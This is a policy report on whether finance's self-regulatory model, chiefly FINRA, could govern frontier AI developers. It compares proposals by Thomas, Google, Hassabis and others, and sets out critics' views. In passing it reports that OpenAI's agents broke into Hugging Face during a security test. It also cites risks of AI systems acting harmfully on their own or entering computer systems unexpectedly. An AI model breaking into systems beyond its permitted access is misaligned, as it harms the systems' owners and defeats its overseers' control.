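# Self-regulation and record-keeping in finance: do they offer lessons for governing AI developers?

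## How self-regulation works in finance

Under self-regulation, the firms in an industry fund a private body that writes rules for them and punishes firms that break those rules. Securities brokerages in the United States have worked this way since the 1930s. Their current body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and several US officials proposed a similar body for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

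"Record" here can mean what self-regulatory bodies achieved and missed, or it can mean books and records, the documents and messages that a regulated firm must create, keep for a set time and produce on request. The two are connected, since an examiner who wants to know what a broker told a client two years ago must rely mostly on what the firm kept.

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) would for now count any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. People disagree about how to regulate these companies because the companies themselves warn of catastrophic risks, Congress has created no regulator for them, and federal officials have improvised. For example, the Commerce Department used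 export controls to make the developer Anthropic disable a new model, then lifted the controls after informal talks.

### Three arrangements

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms. SROs differ most in who oversees them.

No one oversees a voluntary industry body. Firms choose whether to join, agree on standards, and can leave when the standards start to cost them money. Most large AI developers already belong to such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, the Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

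Under supervised self-regulation, the law requires firms to join a self-regulatory body. The industry funds the body, and a public agency approves its rules, hears appeals and can act itself. The rules have the force of law for members. Congress has set up such bodies for securities, futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

Under direct public regulation, government employees write the rules, examine the firms and bring the cases, with no private body in between. Some members of Congress want to regulate brokerages this way. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act would give the SEC FINRA's powers to write rules and to examine and punish firms. The bill has made little progress. Doubters ask whether the SEC, which lost hundreds of employees in 2025, could take on thousands of examinations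 a year that industry fees now pay for. The same article quotes the head of a financial technology company, who claims that the brokers and advisers he hears from would all prefer the SEC because it has fewer rules. That is one vendor's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that the private regulator is always more lenient.

Supervised self-regulation is also less distinct from direct regulation than the names suggest. Thomas, who wants an SRO for AI, concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency an SRO's advantages: industry funding, market salaries, faster rulemaking, and industry experts on its committees. He argues for an SRO because Congress does not do this in practice.

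### FINRA step by step

The rest of the system depends on compulsory membership. A brokerage that wants to trade securities for the public has to join FINRA and has no rival body to choose instead. As Thomas points out, FINRA's rules therefore govern at least one side of nearly every securities transaction in the country. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts membership at about 3,200 firms. In 2025 these firms had 639,723 registered representatives, the licensed individuals who deal with customers, according to an industry snapshot from FINRA (2026). That was 5 percent more than in 2021, while the number of firms has fallen. Most members are small. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 2,847 firms with 150 or fewer registered people in April 2026 and only 156 with 500 or more.

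The members pay for their own regulation. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1,224 million and operating revenue of $1,623 million. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of representatives. About a quarter comes from charges for services such as broker registration and qualification exams. Most of the rest comes from stock exchanges that hire FINRA to do regulatory work for them. Thomas, using a slightly older figure of $1.3 billion, describes FINRA's budget as almost as large as the SEC's.

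FINRA plans that budget each year as if it will collect no fines. Its board or the board's finance committee must approve any use of fine money, and FINRA does not consider fines when setting staff pay. The aim is to remove any temptation to fine firms for revenue. Thomas notes that critics still see a conflict of interest in letting FINRA spend the money at all. Fines are modest relative to the rest of FINRA's finances. They came to $77.6 million in 2025, about half of the $150 million in fee rebates to members that FINRA booked that year.

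FINRA is run by a Board of Governors. Its board page lists 11 seats for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive, though twelve public governors were serving at the end of June 2026. Having more public than industry governors is meant to guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a brokerage or a self-regulatory organization. People who used to work in the industry can still qualify, and the public governors of 2026 include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley.

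Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three, so the 156 large firms have as many elected seats as the 2,847 small ones. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends.

FINRA's board may lose its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on November 2, 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board, of 13 to 20 members, on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The audit committee would keep its public majority. The board's current balance dates back to a 1996 SEC order against FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC found that NASD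 had overseen the market inadequately and that Nasdaq's dealers had too much influence over NASD's regulatory work. FINRA now argues that the sale of Nasdaq, completed in 2006, ended the conflict behind the order. The sale did end that conflict, but a plainer one remains, because brokerages would hold most of the votes on the board of the body that polices them. To address this, FINRA relies on its other safeguards, including independent adjudicators and the SEC.

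FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. FINRA files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. A wholesale rewrite needs SEC approval first, which Thomas says often takes a few months. New fees and fee increases go through the same filing process. The SEC can also rewrite an SRO's rules itself, though Thomas says it rarely does. FINRA's rules cover how firms treat customers, supervise staff, guard against money laundering and keep records.

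FINRA examines member firms to check whether they follow the rules. In 2025, it carried out 970 risk-based examinations, about three for every ten members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns, and assessed around 15,000 investor complaints. Its computers scan trading across 35 stock and options exchanges for signs of manipulation, covering an average of 885 billion market events a day. FINRA has authority only over its members and their staff, so it refers other suspected fraud and insider trading to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. It referred 1,729 cases in 2025.

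When staff find a violation, the penalties include fines, orders to repay customers, suspensions, bars for individuals and expulsion for firms. Many of these penalties appear in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' histories. Expulsion is the heaviest sanction because a brokerage practically cannot stay in business outside FINRA. The table's figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 come from the annual report.

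| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | Individuals barred | Individuals suspended | Restitution ordered ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 | 47.0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 | 26.2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 | 17.1 |

That makes 20 expulsions in six years, out of more than 3,000 member firms. The 2025 figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, which include cases that FINRA resolved on behalf of exchanges, because the 2025 figures may leave those cases out. FINRA also cautions that counts of formal cases exclude the many investigations that end in informal action or no action. Even without these problems, a low count could reflect either an honest industry or a lenient regulator.

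A firm or broker that contests a FINRA charge goes before a hearing panel, which may include people from other member firms. They can appeal the panel's decision to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Litigation by the brokerage Alpine Securities has raised doubts about FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case.

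Firms have long complained that FINRA's enforcement process is too burdensome, and FINRA has begun to respond. On June 30, 2026, it published a review by two outside experts with 24 recommendations, which National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* summarizes. Several concern Rule 8210, under which FINRA demands documents and testimony from members. The reviewers want senior staff to approve these demands and a neutral decision-maker to hear objections to them. They also want to bar FINRA from investigating some violations more than five years old. FINRA's chief executive has promised to draw on the recommendations but warned that the work will take time.

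### From the 1934 Act to FINRA

The government once had a much smaller role in this system. Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before the SEC existed, and FINRA traces the tradition back more than 200 years. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created the SEC and gave it reserve powers but left the exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the exchanges would lead and government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned", hoping never to have to use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him in its history of the system.

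Dealers also traded securities outside the exchanges, directly with one another and with customers. No exchange had authority over this "over-the-counter" trading. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to it by letting dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

In 1975, after experience had shown that self-regulators were not doing all that the markets needed, Congress enlarged the SEC's power. More of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions became subject to federal approval or review. The SEC could change an SRO's rules, impose its own, and enforce the law directly against firms. It also pressured SROs informally. The Cato Institute calls this shift of authority from private bodies to a public agency the "federalization" of self-regulation, and accepts that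 some of it was justified. Anyone who offers FINRA as a model today is therefore offering the post-1975 arrangement, in which the SEC actively supervises self-regulators instead of holding its power in reserve.

FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's operations for regulating member firms. Until then, both organizations had policed brokerages, and a large firm that belonged to both had to follow two rulebooks and deal with two sets of examiners. The merger did not change the SEC's supervisory powers.

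### Why banks are different

Not all of finance uses this model. In the United States, public agencies do most of the supervising of banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state banking departments. Their examiners are public employees. One reason is that the government insures deposits, so a reckless bank puts public money at risk as well as its customers'. The Comptroller's office gets most of its money from fees it charges the banks it supervises, so at least one advantage that Thomas credits to self-regulation, industry funding, is also available to an ordinary agency.

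Self-regulation developed indirectly in banking. In the nineteenth century banks set up clearing houses, such as the one founded in New York in 1853, to settle checks among themselves. Members valued access, so a clearing house's committee could use the threat of exclusion to demand statements of their finances and inspect their books. Trade associations took on narrower jobs. One of them, Nacha, still writes the operating rules for the network that carries American payroll deposits and direct debits. In the early 1990s British banks adopted a voluntary code of conduct, the Banking Code, that set out how they would treat personal customers. In 2009 the Financial Services Authority, then the public regulator, introduced binding rules that covered most of the same matters.

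## The case for a financial-style self-regulator for AI

Some supporters of a FINRA for AI want Congress to create the body and put a federal agency over it from the start. Others would let AI companies set it up themselves, with federal oversight added later or not at all.

Mark Thomas has made the fullest case for the supervised version, first in April 2026 as a student at Harvard Law School and again in July with a detailed design. He starts from four problems: competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, insiders hold the information a regulator needs, rules fall behind the technology, and some possible harm is irreversible.

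### Thomas's answers to the four problems

Each AI developer might prefer all developers to be careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. A developer that spends longer testing a model releases it later, so it loses customers to faster rivals and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model. Thomas gives two examples. Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its safety testing before release.

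Thomas proposes that Congress require every developer above a threshold to join the SRO and follow its rules, so that no developer could get ahead by skipping a test. He points to brokerages, which compete hard under FINRA's single rulebook. The same law would protect developers from antitrust claims when they agree on safety rules. In July Thomas added that members would have their own reasons to want enforcement, because any given rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always gain when the SRO enforces it.

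Compulsory membership would put all developers under the same rules, but those rules could still be weak. Thomas accepts that an SRO under no pressure would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He therefore wants a supervisor that can demand a rule on a specific topic by a legal deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response is inadequate. Two US regulators each already have half of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard, but it can't impose consequences for a poor one. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Thomas reasons that companies would rather write the rules themselves, so the threat of the supervisor doing it should keep them drafting. His answer to competition therefore depends on the supervisor as much as on compulsory membership.

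Outsiders also know too little to regulate AI developers well. A regulator needs to know what data went into a model, how the developer trained it and how it performed on dangerous tasks. Much of this is either a trade secret or know-how that only the developer's staff have. Even if a government agency obtained this information, it would struggle to hire people who could interpret it. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. An SRO with industry funding could pay that much. It could also have researchers from the developers serve on the committees that draft its rules.

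In April Thomas wanted developers to pay the fees. By July he preferred a charge on compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for AI, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The charge would then also cover foreign and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) whenever they ran on American hardware, and no single developer could use its share of the budget as leverage. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge as a percentage of compute spending, and the supervisor would approve the budget.

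His July design would also have each developer name internal "safety officers," who would together form a standing committee that could take emerging risks straight to the SRO's board. The SRO could require a license for anyone who signs off on a model's safety tests. An officer who approved a bad test could then lose the license, as a broker can, and one who quit over a safety dispute could take it to another employer.

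The third problem is speed. Rules that suited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have needed substantial changes for GPT-4 three years later. Thomas's April proposal copies FINRA's two tracks for changing rules and adds a legal deadline for the agency's review of major changes. An update to a test would count as a minor change and could take effect immediately.

In July, though, he wrote that the private nondelegation doctrine (a constitutional limit on private bodies' use of government power) requires the supervisor to approve every new rule. He did not mention the fast track again. If even a new version of a test has to wait for an official's approval, an AI SRO would lose some of the speed that Thomas gives as a reason to have one.

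Thomas's fourth problem is that a court cannot undo a catastrophe. He has in mind the dangers that the developers themselves emphasize: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways. So he wants the SRO to act before release. In his example, a model scores above a set threshold on the SRO's test of biological risk. The developer must then submit the results of further safety tests before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can sue.

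This part of the plan draws least on FINRA, which mostly examines what firms have already done. Compulsory membership, industry funding and quick rule changes would all help an AI SRO run such tests, but Congress would have to grant it the power to stop a release.

Thomas doubts that lawsuits or insurance could do the same job. A developer that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, so it has too little reason to fear being sued. Insurers can't cover losses on that scale either. He notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion.

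Thomas also argues that rival proposals turn into an SRO once their details are filled in. Under "regulatory markets", for example, a government-organized group of experts sets standards and licenses private auditors, who must approve a developer's model before release. To check the auditors' results, the experts would have to run their own tests, creating a second layer of technical review. A California bill, SB-813, would have a state commission license private verifiers and give legal benefits to the companies they verify. Thomas objects that participation is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could stay out, and that developers would have no direct role in setting the standards. These criticisms are fair, and they show that a regulator needs expertise and compulsory coverage, but they are weaker evidence that it has to be a private body.

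Thomas's best argument for a private body may be political. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency will follow the party in power. The president could not remove an SRO's board members. Thomas would give them staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. The SRO would still be only partly protected, because the supervisor could veto new board members and change rules. He tries to limit the supervisor's influence by confining its rule changes to the SRO's assigned subjects, requiring it to give reasons and allowing appeals to the courts.

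Thomas also thinks Congress could pass such a law. Many companies want a federal statute that overrides state AI laws, safety advocates want rules with real penalties, and each side can block the other. An SRO offers something to both. According to a figure he cites, 80 percent of American adults want government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

### Four designs compared

Two months after Thomas's first article, Google proposed a federally supervised Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) as a middle path between heavy regulation and none. Its paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), links to Thomas's article and lists FINRA, the grid's SRO, state bar associations and the American Medical Association as precedents. The American Medical Association is a poor precedent, because membership is voluntary and state boards license doctors.

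Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July for an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before the public could use them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. He was open to either a public-private partnership or an SRO like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Thomas reports that Hassabis hoped to have the organization running before the end of 2026.

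Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. They said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, President Trump had not yet seen it, and it could still change. A White House official said on the record only that the administration was considering multiple proposals.

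| | Thomas (July version) | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Bessent-linked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Developers of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations; foreign firms follow the rules but get no vote | Developers of frontier models, with 10^26 operations as a possible first test until a test of capability replaces it | Membership terms unclear; the rules would also cover foreign models | Unclear |
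| Who pays | Compute providers, who pass on the cost | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Who sits on the board | Independent governors, with a majority of two or three, and industry governors whom members elect | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated ratio | Independent technical experts | Unclear |
| Who supervises | A new agency in the Commerce Department | A federal agency, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government | The SEC |
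| Who tests | The SRO's own staff | At first, outside auditors check each developer's procedures; later they might check the models too | The new body, using methods it develops with agencies and national laboratories | Unclear |
| Who punishes | The SRO for lighter penalties; the supervisor for suspensions and large fines | The FARO enforces its rules, but Google names no penalties | No penalties described | Unclear |

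The designs differ most on testing. Thomas would send the SRO's staff to audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including models that only the developer's own employees use. Google would start with much lighter requirements. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Audits against common standards would come later, once the FARO had adopted some.

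Google would also limit auditors to a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (a developer's summaries of what a model can do and how it was tested). The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google's reasons are consistency and the protection of trade secrets. But a FINRA examiner can demand documents and testimony that a firm did not volunteer. An auditor with only a fixed set of documents would have trouble discovering what a developer had left out.

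Thomas would also use a different supervisor. The SEC has decades of experience with SROs, but he thinks it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. CAISI is now part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. Thomas would move CAISI's testing and interagency work out of the institute and leave the rest of CAISI there. In April he had preferred an entirely new agency, so that CAISI could keep its existing job.

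Thomas also changed how his board would be chosen. In April he proposed a seat for every member company, but in July he switched to elected industry seats, because giving every company a seat would make the board too large and could let a single company push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independent candidates would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Thomas describes Hassabis's model as a board of winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. He thinks judgment, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight matter more for governors, since technical staff would write the rules.

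Foreign models are hard to cover under any of these designs. Thomas would regulate access to them, but would not let Chinese companies vote on American rules or take part in tests of an American model's hacking abilities. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified its US version. The supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed testing, and a company that wanted to use one would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could get around these rules, but expects them to work for businesses, which account for most use. Google hopes that other governments will eventually accept the FARO's verdicts in return for American acceptance of theirs.

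### Starting without a supervisor

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Most other public details about the plan come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on testing and auditing on September 12. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, also from The Information, reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*,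 repeated the story but warned that her own outlet had not verified it.

A Chinese journalist's summary gives the most detail. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes four tasks for SAFA:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors

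The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation, and the planners expected Meta and many open-weight developers to fall outside the first round. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

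The group was considering well-known people to run it, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. Some others on the list had heard nothing, according to 李. There appears to have been no launch by early December.

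SAFA seems to have been its founders' second choice. The three companies first wanted to build a regulator with the government, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. According to Stan, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who run Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, and both come from The Information's unnamed sources. It is unclear whether this draft came from the plan linked to Bessent. After the draft stalled, according to the same sources, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

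The argument for going ahead is that early standards are better than a law that may arrive too late. Congress was making little progress on one before the November elections, while the models kept improving. In July, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Neither a common format for reporting such incidents nor minimum qualifications for auditors would need an act of Congress. If Congress later passes a law, it could adopt standards that developers have already tried.

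Thomas agrees that some work can start before Congress passes a law, but he would keep the government involved. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The new body would send its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that ignored the guidelines. Companies would have a reason to join early because the first members would shape norms that a later law would probably keep.

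SAFA, as reported, has neither the official approval nor the purchasing rule, so the case for it is strongest for shared technical work. Three developers can agree on an incident form within months, but they can't make a fourth company use it. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Without Meta, SAFA would leave Thomas's first problem partly unsolved, because its members would still face a large rival free to move faster.

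### The White House accord

Meta did join a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which it signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the text relies on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation. The phrase "morally binding" in the title is Trump's.

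According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to introduce strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, form internal teams for this purpose, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord covers more companies than SAFA would at first, but it creates no common body. Each company sets its own controls and hires its own auditor. The nearest equivalent in finance would be a brokerage that has a compliance department but is not examined by FINRA.

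The government's role is to follow up. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director, Jay Clayton, has experience supervising FINRA because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, which CNA reports, citing a White House statement.

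| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment, so that they do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of each company's board meet to review compliance |

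The order of these dates is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may hire an auditor before either knows what the audit will check. SAFA hopes to set qualifications for auditors, but it may not exist by then either. The wording on board committees is also softer than the rest. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the whole accord nonbinding.

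Still, the accord gives some support to the argument for early standards. Within about nine weeks, six competing companies, including Meta, went from general promises to dated commitments. Congress passed no new AI law over roughly the same period, as an Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out.

Anthropic takes part in both voluntary efforts, but its chief executive does not think they are enough. On November 30 Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and he wanted the government to be able to block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Large Democratic gains in the November elections have made such a law more likely, according to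 The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Legislation may therefore come sooner than the three companies had reason to expect when they turned to SAFA.

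## The case against copying the financial model

Most critics of a FINRA for AI agree with its supporters that developers need more regulation, but doubt that finance is the right model. Some see FINRA's history as a warning against letting an industry police itself. The Cato Institute would let private bodies do the testing and leave punishment to government. Others could accept a body like FINRA but expect it to face problems that FINRA has never had.

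### Finance as a warning

Graham Steele was the Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions from November 2021 to January 2024, according to his Just Security profile. He is now a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, which published his essay *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* on September 23, 2026. Steele thinks AI clearly needs more regulation, but he worries that badly designed rules would entrench a few established companies and enrich their investors while the public lost out. He would give self-regulatory organizations a narrow role, as one part of AI regulation and never a replacement for public oversight.

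An SRO could favor incumbents without anyone breaking a rule. The largest developers would supply many of the experts who draft the standards, and those experts would tend to choose standards their own companies already meet. A smaller company would have to pay for the same tests out of much lower revenue. Elizabeth Wilkins warns in *Fear Itself* (2026), also for the Roosevelt Institute, that companies can use "safety" to keep out competitors, and that this is easier to justify when the risk is scarier. She also worries that talk of existential risk will distract from more immediate harms, and she wants workers and civil society to have a say.

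Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has said that a small group of AI companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but their rules could also hurt companies like his. Thomas partly addresses this worry by exempting every developer below his computing threshold. A challenger would still come under the incumbents' rules at about the time it became a serious rival.

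Critics also say that FINRA goes easy on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerages ahead of the investors it should protect (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Brad Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he used to run FINRA's enforcement department. He thinks its fines are too low, and says some of the larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations."

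Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" and so warn investors away. FINRA didn't label any firms in the first year it had this power. SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public information about customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral, and FINRA may have known things about these firms that the public didn't.

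If Bennett is right, the problem could be worse in AI. A developer that releases a model a month early may gain customers and investors worth far more than any fine that a board with industry members would set. Fines alone would do little to deter early releases, so an AI SRO would need the power to delay or withdraw a model.

Google's FARO, which companies would fund and help to govern, has drawn similar criticism. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, writes that this arrangement doesn't guarantee failure but that the FARO's independence would need protection. He is more troubled that Google wants the FARO to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race." A regulator should be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete. If its mandate also includes speed,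 a company can present its own release schedule as a national interest.

Gondwe would require a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law and managed independently, public summaries of audit findings, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies. Thomas's July design already includes the board majority and the statutory funding, but Google's paper contains no commitment to either.

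FINRA's critics on the right make nearly the opposite complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go* calls SROs "an administrative state inside the administrative state", with regulatory and taxing powers but none of the due process and transparency that people expect from government. Both complaints could be true, because a private regulator can be lenient with large firms and still give small ones too little protection when it brings cases against them.

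In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a post about his proposal, Thomas accepts that capture is a real concern but says every way of regulating AI faces it, including the present one. He argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying the public can't see, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process in which government and outside groups have set roles.

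That is a good argument against leaving things as they are. It is weaker against a public agency, because companies can lobby an agency but do not elect its board members. An SRO might not replace lobbying either, because companies could also lobby the supervisor.

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want such an agency. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, published on December 2, 2026, they compare current policy to software that has been patched too often, because government keeps applying laws that Congress wrote for other industries and each patch makes the next one harder. They write that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary now but would not address the data, cloud and search markets that AI depends on. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They cite the Commerce Department's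 use of export controls against Anthropic as a failure of improvised regulation. Thomas uses the same episode to argue for an SRO, so it is stronger evidence for having some kind of permanent regulator than for either design.

Supporters of self-regulation answer that agencies have become weaker, but the court rulings that weakened them would also weaken an SRO's supervisor. *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that companies have gained stronger procedural protections when agencies bring cases against them. For these reasons, it predicts that industry self-regulation will become a main way of governing AI in the near term. But if a company can delay an agency's own rules in court, it can probably also challenge the agency's approval of an SRO's rules.

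Steele's warning applies most directly to SAFA, which would start without a public supervisor. Thomas also wants public oversight, and differs from Steele mainly on how much of the work to leave to the private body.

### Copying only parts of FINRA

The Cato Institute objects to giving one organization so many functions. Different supporters of an AI SRO have suggested that it write standards, accredit auditors, inspect developers, demand internal records, settle disputes, certify models, order fixes, suspend releases and impose fines. These tasks require different skills and raise different legal problems. A body that did all of them could decide which companies may compete and which models reach the market, and blocking one model could cost a company billions of dollars.

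Government would have to supervise a body with that much power closely. The Constitution lets private bodies help run a regulatory program only if public officials keep ultimate authority, and the more a private body can force on unwilling companies, the more supervision it needs. Congress would have to require enough supervision to hold the SRO accountable for its use of public power, but tight supervision would add the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The Cato Institute thinks this has already happened in securities regulation, as the SEC has taken more control of FINRA and its predecessors.

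Thomas's move from a fast track for new tests to official approval of every rule shows the same pressure.

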